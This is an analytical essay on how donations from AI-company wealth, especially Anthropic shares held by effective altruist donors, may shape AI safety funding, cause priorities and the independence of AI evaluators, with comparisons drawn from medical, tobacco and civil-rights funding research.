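Donors who never comment on a grantee's work can still change what a movement says, mainly by choosing whom to fund. Grantees may avoid subjects that could cost them money, and their budgets may rise and fall with a company's share price. People also move between funders, grantees and AI companies, and effective altruism's ties to Anthropic are extensive and well documented. There is much less evidence that AI money has changed anyone's conclusions. The best studies of how funders affect conclusions and priorities come from medicine, tobacco and the American civil rights movement.

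### Choosing whom to fund

Suppose ten AI safety groups have ten staff each. Five help AI companies test their models, and five campaign for a halt to AI development. New donors give each testing group enough to hire 40 more people and give the campaigners nothing. The field now has 250 testers and 50 campaigners, so the campaigners' share has fallen from half to a sixth, although nobody changed their mind or suppressed a report. A graduate looking for work would find five times as many jobs in testing, and might reasonably conclude that most experts think testing matters more.

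Anthropic's staff could cause a shift like this without coordinating. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. According to Transformer, he wants AI companies to keep adding safety measures that don't slow their work. A donor who agrees with him would probably fund model testers and technical researchers before campaigners. Transformer described MIRI and the protest group PauseAI as unlikely to receive much Anthropic money.

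Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is weak evidence, since a funder might turn PauseAI down because it doubts that protests work. Owning Anthropic shares hasn't stopped Dustin Moskovitz from giving MIRI $10 million, or Jaan Tallinn from funding groups that want legal limits on AI. But both men were rich before they invested, and neither works at Anthropic. Donations by Anthropic's staff will be a better test of whether owning shares affects what people fund, but most of them can't sell or give away their shares until 2027.

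### Avoiding subjects that might cost money

According to the resource dependence theory that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), an outsider's power over an organisation depends on how much the organisation needs what the outsider supplies, how freely the outsider can decide who gets it, and how few other suppliers there are. Managers know who pays for their work and tend to adjust it without being asked. They can reduce this pressure, for example by finding more donors or building up savings.

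By these criteria, Coefficient Giving has a lot of potential power over Epoch AI, because it supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's donations. It has far less over GiveWell, which has thousands of other donors. The theory can identify which organisations are under pressure, but it can't predict which of them will give in.

Self-censorship is hard to document because unwritten reports leave little evidence. In the clearest admission so far, which concerned a different subject, Moskovitz accepted that Good Ventures' withdrawal from several causes had a chilling effect at Open Philanthropy, though he had at least explained his reasons in public. A researcher has much less information about how several hundred Anthropic employees would react to a critical report, and might be cautious as a result.

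A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people may hesitate to criticise Anthropic because their funders have ties to it, even if those funders would never punish them for it. The commenter also worried that people might criticise OpenAI too harshly. Expected donations could have the same effect, since a group that hopes to ask Anthropic's staff for money in 2027 has a reason to be tactful about the company in 2026.

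Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. But an organisation that tests AI models has a strong reason to stay independent, because its findings are of little use if nobody trusts them. Transformer quoted a warning that groups funded by AI money could start to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives partly to avoid that impression.

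### Budgets that follow a share price

A grantee whose donors hold Anthropic shares has a financial interest in the company, but for most kinds of criticism that interest is small. Suppose a group expects $10 million over several years from such donors, and it publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 1%, a loss of $15 billion in the company's value at the listing price. If the donors cut their giving by the same 1%, the group would lose $100,000. If the report annoyed them enough to stop giving, it would lose the whole $10 million. The group therefore has much more reason to worry about annoying its donors than about lowering the share price.

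That changes if the group proposes something that would hurt the whole business. A law against training larger models might halve the share price, which would cost the group $5 million. Every other group that relied on the same donors would also lose half its money, and the donors could not prevent this even if they supported the law. People who think AI might kill everyone should be willing to accept a smaller budget, but they would be campaigning for a law that could put many of their colleagues out of work.

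### People who move between funder, grantee and company

Karnofsky's career connects the movement's largest grantmaker with Anthropic. After co-founding and running Open Philanthropy, he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. According to Harvard's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, he wrote there about how voluntary commitments such as the Responsible Scaling Policy could reduce the risks from AI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on that policy. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Anthropic did not announce the hire, which became known after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

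Karnofsky reports to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, not to his own wife. He has disclosed that, through her, he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no public evidence that he has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since he left. But he spent years building the organisation, and former colleagues who trust his judgement may give Anthropic more benefit of the doubt than they would give a company where they knew no one.

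Joe Carlsmith made a similar move in November 2025. He had led the Open Philanthropy team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that the team wanted even readers who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow its reasoning and find the mistakes. Publishing arguments this way offers some protection against bias, because critics can check them without knowing who the writer's friends or future employer are.

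Anthropic also recruits from the movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Transformer reported that this was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. A young researcher at an AI safety group may therefore see Anthropic as a possible employer as well as a source of donations, and could care more about a job offer than about any grant.

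Defenders of these moves think they make AI safer. Karnofsky has argued that a leading AI company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out rules that governments could later impose, and learn what advanced AI can do. If he is right, a movement worried about AI should want some of its best people at Anthropic. But the outsiders who judge the company's safety work will then often be judging their friends.

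#### Anthropic's trustees

Effective altruists have also helped oversee Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's first members, in 2023, included:

- Zachary Robinson, now chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism
- Kanika Bahl, who runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long funded
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell
- Paul Christiano, a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy

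Robinson and Bahl left the trust in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining it. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Karnofsky had been a visiting scholar. As a trustee, Cuéllar had a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. He left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees as of 21 October: Shah, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was vacant. Of the four, only Shah has worked for an effective altruist organisation, though Fontaine's think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

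Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the ban on trustees owning shares as a safeguard of their independence, but the ban covers only their own money. Robinson had no shares, but the organisation he runs could reasonably hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. When he stepped down, he said the company was "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". A polite farewell in a company announcement is weak evidence of his private views, but it would be awkward for him to criticise those leaders a few months later.

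Effective altruists' seats on the trust probably gave them less power than the trust's formal role suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The departures of Robinson and Bahl reduced the conflict of interest but also left the trust with fewer people from a movement that takes the dangers of AI seriously.

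Some critics think money is only part of the problem. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. If its members are sincerely open to that, new donors won't change their minds.

### The "Moloch" argument

In spring 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum combined several of these routes into one argument. The essay borrows the image of Moloch from the blogger Scott Alexander, who used it for situations in which competition produces results that nobody wants. Its causal chain has six links:

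1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes.
2. That drew people who shared their views into AI companies.
3. Some of those companies, such as Anthropic, became enormously valuable.
4. Their employees became rich.
5. The employees' money is now flowing back to effective altruist organisations, through advisers and funds that the movement built.
6. Some of those organisations evaluate or oversee the companies that made the donors rich.

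The writer adds that effective altruists are good at asking whether an organisation's work is cost-effective, but may find it much harder to ask whether their donors' financial interests have shaped what they count as cost-effective.

Good evidence supports the first four links. The fifth is mostly a forecast, since Anthropic's staff have given very little to working charities so far. The sixth is true of only some organisations, and METR's funding rules partly break it.

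The essay's concern applies most strongly to AI safety, where results provide so little feedback. Researchers can count the deaths if a malaria programme fails, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research group prevented. Funders therefore rely on expert opinion about which work is good, and many of the experts work at AI companies or at groups with the same donors. As a result, a mistaken view that suited those companies could last a long time.

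#### The weakest step

The writer thinks the weakest step in the argument is the move from many individual preferences to what the essay calls "structural capture", because Anthropic has thousands of employees and some of them dislike its policies. But the writer argues that employees need only agree enough to influence the field's direction, and that they probably do because they share an employer, friends, advisers and a financial interest. The writer also accepts a commenter's point that hiring already skews employees' views, since people who think nobody should develop the kind of AI Anthropic does rarely apply there.

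The writer argues that capture begins when funding weakens a recipient's ability to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if no such findings exist yet. This answers the most natural objection, that a community is simply funding what it believes in, as churches do when they pay for missionaries and environmentalists do when they pay for environmental campaigns, which few people call capture. By the writer's standard, an institute that depends on a drug company's money has a problem even if its researchers are honest and the drugs work.

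That definition is reasonable, but it makes capture very hard to observe. If Anthropic behaves well, a captured evaluator and an independent one could publish the same favourable report. The writer acknowledges this and makes predictions for the next five years, including that Anthropic money will supply over 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.

The essay also lists forces that could weaken the effect, such as growing government funding and new money from foundations outside effective altruism, including the Hewlett Foundation. Cuéllar chaired Hewlett's board when he joined Anthropic's trust, so even this alternative funder has had a tie to the company.

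Another commenter rejected the comparison with Moloch, arguing that nothing forces Anthropic to build powerful AI and that blaming incentives excuses a free choice. The writer agreed that the comparison did not quite fit. The funding argument doesn't depend on it, because donors and grantees could produce the same result by each making choices they sincerely think are good.

### Drug companies and tobacco companies

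Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more carefully than anyone has in AI safety. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, one would expect about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

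The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may therefore enter before or after a study is run, for instance when a company compares its drug with a weak alternative or leaves a disappointing result unpublished. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. An AI evaluator could be biased in the same way if it ran every test honestly but chose tests its donors' company was likely to pass.

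Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a far larger difference in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 review articles and recorded each one's conclusion, its quality and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry:

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking was not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
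| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, industry ties were the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion. The odds that a review would find no harm were about 88 times as high if its authors had these ties. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to nearly 500, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

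Neither study can fully distinguish changing a researcher's mind from hiring one who already agrees. Tobacco companies looked for sympathetic scientists, some of whom might have reached the same conclusions without the money. The difference hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether passive smoking is dangerous, because the published literature is misleading either way. The AI safety literature would be misleading in the same way if donors funded only researchers who already thought well of Anthropic.

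The comparison is weaker in other ways. A drug company pays for a study of its own product and profits directly if the result is favorable. Anthropic's staff will mostly give as individuals, often through funds that choose the grants for them, and many believed AI was dangerous before they owned any shares.

Donors also don't lose money when shares they have already given away fall in price, though many will keep other shares. All of this suggests that the effect on AI safety research should be smaller than on tobacco research. Nobody has measured it, and there are too few AI safety groups without ties to these donors to make a good comparison.

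### Foundations and the civil rights movement

The civil rights movement is a closer comparison in one way, because its donors supported the cause rather than trying to sell a product. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, 1986) covers foundation grants and protest by Black Americans from the 1950s to 1980. The large grants came after the protests, so the foundations did not create the movement. Most of the money went to moderate organisations with professional staff, such as those that fought court cases, and little went to the groups that had organised the protests.

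Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the foundations had channelled the movement more than they had bought it off. Professional organisations helped secure and enforce the protesters' gains, but could not replace the protests. Donors to AI safety could have a similar effect if they funded technical research and policy analysis generously while leaving protest groups to rely on small gifts.

Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, found a more direct influence in letters and other records from the 1920s and 1930s. The NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, had made lynching and mob violence its main concern. It badly needed money, and the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, was more interested in labour and education. Francis argues that the fund used its money to steer the NAACP towards a campaign over education, which she calls "movement capture". The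 fund was much more willing to pay for some parts of the struggle than for others, though it did not oppose racial equality or pay anyone to lie.

This is a single case, and other explanations are possible. In 1922, senators blocked a bill against lynching that the NAACP had spent years promoting, so its leaders had their own reasons to try something else. James Weldon Johnson, one of those leaders, also sat on the Garland Fund's board, so it is hard to tell whether the fund influenced the NAACP or the reverse. The legal campaign eventually led to the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, and nobody can know what a longer campaign against lynching would have achieved.

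The Garland Fund's wealth was also mostly in shares. In 1930 it approved about $100,000 for the NAACP's legal campaign. The NAACP had adjusted its plans to suit the fund, but the Depression destroyed so much of the fund's wealth that it paid only a fraction of the grant.

The comparison fails in one important respect. The NAACP had members across the country and its own agenda before the fund arrived, so Francis could compare its priorities before and after. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have supported AI safety since it was a tiny field, and many of its organisations would not exist without them. There was never a large, independently funded AI safety movement whose original priorities researchers could compare with its current ones to see how much the donors have changed it.

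## Has AI wealth changed which causes the movements support?

Effective altruism's largest funder made AI risk a priority in 2016, almost five years before Anthropic existed, so AI wealth can't explain that choice. AI wealth has more clearly affected how fast donors give. In 2026 Coefficient Giving sharply increased its spending on both AI safety and global health, partly because it expected much more money to arrive.

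### How the split among causes has changed

By a rough estimate, effective altruists gave $416 million in 2019. Moore's estimate for 2025 is about $2 billion.

| Cause | 2019 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 44% | $1 billion | 50% |
| AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks | $92 million | 22% | $600 million | 30% |
| Animals | $55 million | 13% | $200 million | 10% |
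| Everything else | $84 million | 20% | $200 million | 10% |

The two estimates come from different people using different categories, so a change of a few percentage points means little. Global health seems to have kept about half of the money while the total grew nearly fivefold. Funding for AI grew faster than the total. It was about $40 million in 2019, or 10% of the total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. That one funder's commitment is about 17% of Moore's total.

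The evidence for the years in between is less clear. Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, combined several funders' grant databases and at first concluded that grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was crowding out funding for global health. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that the data left out some large donors. After adding more sources, Rubens withdrew the conclusion that funding was falling. GiveWell's grants had held steady, though they had not grown as fast as the rest.

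One reader calculated from the original data that, after inflation, grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for catastrophic risks and 23% for animals. This is not what one would expect if AI had been taking money from other causes. Within catastrophic risks, Rubens found that funding for AI had risen from earlier years, while funding for other risks had stayed about the same. Another reader doubted this because several well-known groups that study other catastrophes had shrunk.

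Animal charities have the most reason to complain about their share. Surveys suggest that the movement's members and leaders want about 18% to 24% of its resources to go to animals, but by one count they got 7% of the money in 2025. But AI also got less than respondents wanted. Global health was the only cause that got more, probably because GiveWell attracts many donors who have never joined the movement. Animals were also on track to get only about 5% in 2022, before any Anthropic money could have reached charities.

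Attention may have shifted more than money. A fundraiser with 12 years' experience in animal welfare recalled that conferences had whole floors of sessions on animals five years earlier, and said that people are now lucky to find one panel.

### AI risk came before AI wealth

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, began funding AI safety in 2015. Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI safety would be a major priority that year. He was worried about AI that could change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the problem was extremely important, that few people were working on it, and that a funder could make reasonable progress. He called funding this work a larger "bet" than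 those Open Philanthropy was making on its other causes.

Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares five years later, and Tallinn was also worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind. Concern about AI seems to have led both men to invest.

This settles only how their interest began. Owning the shares could still have made them or their advisers keener on AI later. Berger offers a different explanation in his 2025 letter. He was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Coefficient Giving had him working mainly on global health, and every year he half expected AI progress to slow down. He changed his mind because it didn't, and someone with no money in AI could have done the same.

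### Faster spending since 2024

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

In March Berger wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. Coefficient Giving has since given two main reasons for increasing its giving faster: powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected, and a wave of new donations may be coming. It wants AI safety organisations to grow now so that they can use those donations well.

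These reasons are hard to separate because better AI models increase both the danger from AI and the value of AI companies. Comparing AI grants with biosecurity grants offers a partial check. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose about fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, while its AI grants rose about sixfold. If the donors' shares had biased them towards AI, one might expect a bigger gap. The check is only partial because people who worry about AI also worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

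### 80,000 Hours turns towards AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. The version on the organisation's website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), is slightly more cautious, with a timeframe of "within the next decade". Both argue that the risks are large and that few people are working on them.

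80,000 Hours kept its articles on other causes online, but planned for roughly 80% of its new podcasts and other content to be about AGI. One critic saw this as an announcement that the organisation had finished comparing causes, which had been the core of its work, and would now help people with only one. The organisation replied that the change was smaller than it looked, because it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years. It accepted that it might lose some of its traditional audience.

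There is no evidence that AI wealth caused the change. 80,000 Hours had a consistent view before 2025, and Anthropic's staff had given very little by then. But 80,000 Hours relies on outside funders, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, was moving the same way. The decision also matters for future funding, because a student who would once have read about malaria, animals and AI on equal terms will now mostly hear about AI, and may become a donor or grantmaker in ten years.

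### A billion dollars for global health

Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's charities is the clearest case so far of AI wealth affecting a cause other than AI. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving promised them $175 million for 2026 and noted that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. Seven months later, it raised the promise to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), nearly doubling the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

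Its main reason was that it expected more money later, from Good Ventures and from other donors. If the best health programmes will have plenty of money in 2028, a donor can save more lives by filling gaps in 2026. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new countries.

Coefficient Giving wrote that its expectations had changed a lot in a few months because future funding depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but Anthropic shares seem the most likely candidate, since the company's value had risen more than fivefold since the previous autumn.

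Coefficient Giving also based the decision on its view that if people manage the arrival of powerful AI safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need less charity. A dollar saved for 2040 might then do much less good than a dollar spent now. Coefficient Giving's last reason was that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster.

#### What the lower thresholds mean

GiveWell compares how much good programmes do per dollar with a benchmark based on an old estimate of the good done by giving cash to poor families. Earlier in 2026 it lowered its minimum for a grant from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may lead to about $90 million in extra grants this year.

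Coefficient Giving halved its minimum cost-effectiveness for global health from about 2,000 to about 1,000 on its scale, which only returned it to its level in 2022 and 2023. A health programme must now save a year of healthy life for $100 or less, compared with about $50 before. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, 1,000 is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell was still turning down programmes that Coefficient Giving would have accepted. Sending GiveWell more money was a way to close that gap.

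GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025. Before the new commitment, it had published a goal of at least $500 million for 2026, and it now expects to approach or pass $1 billion. Its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. About $50 million of its 2026 grants directly address cuts to foreign aid. Coefficient Giving did not give the cuts as a reason for its decision.

### Does AI money crowd out global health?

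The 2026 figures don't support that claim in its simplest form. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell's programmes $100 million and committed three and a half times as much to AI safety. In 2026 the two will get roughly equal amounts. Together they will take Coefficient Giving past the $2 billion total that Smith reported for the year, so its growth is much larger than the one-off gift to GiveWell.

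But that gift is a one-off. If GiveWell's share went back to $175 million in 2027 and AI safety stayed at $1 billion, AI safety would get nearly six times as much. The commitment shows that AI wealth can help global health, but it is weak evidence of how the money will be split in later years.

Money spent on AI safety also can't be spent on health programmes. At $100 per year of healthy life, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI safety would buy 10 million such years. The true figure would be lower, because some of the money would go to less effective programmes once the best ones were fully funded. Someone who thinks the AI work is mostly useless should be horrified by that loss, while someone who thinks it slightly reduces the chance of human extinction may consider the money well spent. They disagree about AI risk, and would still disagree if all the money came from Facebook wealth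 rather than AI wealth.

The greater danger for health charities may be expanding to prepare for money that never arrives. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving explains that future funding depends on the value of the assets, the share that donors give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health. These factors multiply, so if each turned out to be half of what Coefficient Giving expected, global health would get an eighth of the expected money. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and has decided to take the risk.

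### What Anthropic's staff want to fund

Nobody has published a survey of which causes Anthropic's staff prefer. People on the Effective Altruism Forum usually assume they will favour AI safety, and one commenter expected a strong focus on projects in the United States. These are guesses by outsiders. When someone wondered why staff had said so little about their plans, another person sensibly replied that few people announce their donations a year or two ahead.

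The limited evidence comes mainly from staff whom effective altruists already know. Nearly 30 employees registered for the San Francisco conference, about 0.6% of the company's present workforce. That percentage may understate the movement's influence, because early staff own far more valuable shares than recent recruits, but it would still be a mistake to treat the registrants as typical.

Animal advocates worry about being overlooked. *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* (2026) argues that people excited by the new money are looking for new problems when an enormous one, animal suffering, is already obvious. It is not yet known whether the staff agree.

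### The case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half of his income, considered drawing on his savings to give more in December 2025. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people one year and $10 million the next. If he had $200,000, he could give it all in the first year or split it evenly between the two. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's income in the first year but only 1% in the next, when it would probably do less good.

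A reader objected that large funders should already have moved money between years until an extra dollar did about as much good in each. The reader thought it would be a bit surprising if the funders had misjudged the Anthropic money badly enough for the value of an extra dollar to drop much in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's announcement suggests that they had. Coefficient Giving halved the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of global health grants after its expectations changed within months. By its own measure, an extra dollar therefore did about twice as much good before the change as after it. This supports Kaufman's argument, at least for global health. He acknowledged that the argument would fail if Anthropic's staff turned out to want different things from him.

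### Worries about the movement's culture

Money can also affect causes by changing what people in the movement admire. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) describes the same unease as in 2022, when Rowe drafted but never published a post criticizing the movement's involvement in a political campaign. Rowe doesn't think Anthropic is a fraud like FTX, and expects the new money to do good overall. But Rowe complains that effective altruism, which used to help people make hard moral choices, now offers the most tempting ways to avoid them.

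When writing the essay, Rowe was leaving a job to start a charity with one narrow purpose, which seemed on paper to be the option that would do the most good. Others in the movement kept hinting that this was a mistake. They offered jobs that paid much more for work with vaguer benefits, and urged Rowe to move to San Francisco to gain influence. Rowe noticed that some of these options had no appeal without the money or closeness to power. Many of Rowe's acquaintances were also spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

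The replies were mostly sympathetic, but some raised fair objections. One person suggested that the people urging Rowe to move might disagree about what does the most good, and that it is better to argue about particular projects than about the general mood. Another pointed out that animal welfare and global poverty had huge funding gaps even in the FTX years, and that the movement doesn't seem to have too much money to the qualified people, probably thousands of them, who still can't get a job in it.

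People also argued about whether power corrupts effective altruists at all. Ben West knew of few convincing cases, and thought that most people who had gone from AI safety to building stronger AI had been open to doing so from the start. Someone else replied that a clever person corrupted by money would also have thoughtful reasons, so West's standard of evidence might miss most real cases. Both points seem right, so outsiders have little evidence except how people act when their interests and principles conflict.

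*The funding conversation we left unfinished* makes the related argument that the movement never worked out how plentiful money affects people who are used to trusting one another. The problem outlasted FTX's money. In early 2024 the blogger Ozy, whom the paper quotes, complained that some effective altruists were drawn to travel, adventure and famous friends, and reminded them that "dollars are denominated in lives".

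A sceptical commenter called the expectation of a windfall wishful thinking. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn all manage their own giving, and a careful Anthropic billionaire would probably do the same rather than give to the movement in general. If so, the culture might be safer than Rowe fears. But people can start changing their plans to please rich donors before any money arrives, and Rowe's account suggests that some already have.

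### Whether donors should decide

Even if AI wealth funded exactly the right causes, a few hundred people would be choosing them. Rob Reich and Alexander Berger argued about this at Asterisk's July event. (Coefficient Giving is one of the magazine's funders.)

Reich thinks large gifts turn private wealth into public influence, so people should scrutinise them before being grateful for them. His example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school course while exercising, liked it, and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money to act on them. The public helps to pay for such choices through tax breaks, and Reich sees no reason why it should subsidise rich people merely for expressing their values. He thinks donors should fund long experiments that governments and markets won't try, then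 ask voters or legislatures to adopt the ones that work.

Berger came to philanthropy after asking what he personally owed other people, and he first advised donors who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's gift as the same kind of act on a larger scale. Small donors don't need public permission to buy bednets, and he thinks large donors shouldn't either. He also argues that democracy leaves many people out. The children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies, and farm animals have even less influence.

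Reich and Berger also agree in part. Reich accepts that his theory doesn't transfer easily to global giving, because there is no world government to ask, and he recommended both Coefficient Giving and GiveWell's charities to new donors. Berger thinks the tax system favours the rich too much. He singled out the rule that lets people avoid capital gains tax by donating shares that have risen in value, as many of Anthropic's staff will do.

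Their disagreement matters most for AI. A family can leave a free bednet unused, but nobody can opt out of an AI law that donors helped pass, or of AI's effects if donors helped block a law. Reich's demand for public approval is therefore more compelling for AI than for global health. Berger's point about people without a vote also applies, since AI built in California could harm people in Kenya who have no say over American law.

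The philosopher Leif Wenar has long criticised effective altruists for overestimating how well distant donors understand the lives they try to change. If he is right, Anthropic's staff are probably better qualified to judge AI research than health programmes in villages they have never visited. But AI research is also where their shares give them the strongest reason to prefer some answers to others. A donor who wanted to avoid that conflict of interest could give to malaria charities and let GiveWell choose the programmes.

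## Do the recipients go easy on AI companies, or spread alarm that serves them?

Some critics say this money makes AI safety groups go easy on AI companies, while others say it pays for exaggerated warnings that lead to laws Anthropic wants. Neither accusation fits the public record well. In November 2026 the leaders of groups that Moskovitz and Tallinn fund signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and the most alarmed groups want laws that would cost its shareholders a fortune. The first accusation has more support if it is about which groups get funded, because protest groups receive tiny sums compared with technical researchers.

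### The accusation of softness

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spent a decade as an organiser and researcher in effective altruism before campaigning for a pause in AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy "just lied" to her in 2023 by giving her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and that she now knows it did so to serve Anthropic's interests.

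Elmore also complains more broadly that effective altruists take it for granted that AI safety means "being on the good side of the AI labs", because they trained for technical research and that work has the highest status. In an earlier appeal for donations, she wrote that several people had told her they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, in case the companies stopped cooperating with their organisation or with the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but the pressure it describes has little to do with donations, since a group that tests unreleased models needs a company's permission to see them, whoever funds the group.

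Some people still in the movement share part of this worry. Replying to Abraham Rowe's essay, Nick Laing, who works on global health in Uganda, complained that people on the Effective Altruism Forum don't like to give conflicts of interest any weight. His main example was Holden Karnofsky's defence of the new Responsible Scaling Policy, which Laing found less convincing than Karnofsky's usual arguments. He suggested trusting people somewhat less when they have money or power at stake, while still answering what they say. Another reader replied that people on the forum constantly discuss how safety researchers end up building stronger AI, and asked Laing for examples of anyone objecting.

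The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the two sides are too close for the distinction to mean much, and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres also told Transformer that effective altruists had long worried about their values drifting, and that this had happened to some leading figures. Shultz dismisses the Amodeis' attempts to distance themselves from the movement in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026). In 2010 Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about which of two health charities should get his $10,000.

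If Torres is right, effective altruists who assess Anthropic are assessing their own side, whether or not anyone pays them. But many of Anthropic's harshest critics also come from effective altruism.

### The accusation of paid alarm

Kevin Bass, the critic who estimated the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, says the company has built a "regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". He argues that as Anthropic's shares rise, the foundation that holds them can give more to AI safety groups and to journalism about AI. These recipients warn the public about AI, which in his view makes Anthropic's models sound more powerful and creates demand for regulation and for evaluators such as METR. That makes Anthropic more valuable, so the foundation can give even more.

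The argument's main strength is that the loop could work even if everyone in it were sincere. It could also work if the new laws hurt Anthropic, as long as they hurt its rivals more. Suppose a law made every developer of advanced AI spend $50 million a year on outside testing. That would take half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million a year, but only a tiny share of Anthropic's.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more political version of this argument. The group campaigns against what it considers online censorship, and compares AI safety evaluators to the disinformation experts who once pressed social media companies to remove posts. It argues that supposedly neutral experts are using friends in government, industry and the press to become overseers of a new technology. It calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and objects to the METR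 chief executive's support for open borders. These points might explain why conservatives distrust METR, but they aren't evidence that its test results are wrong.

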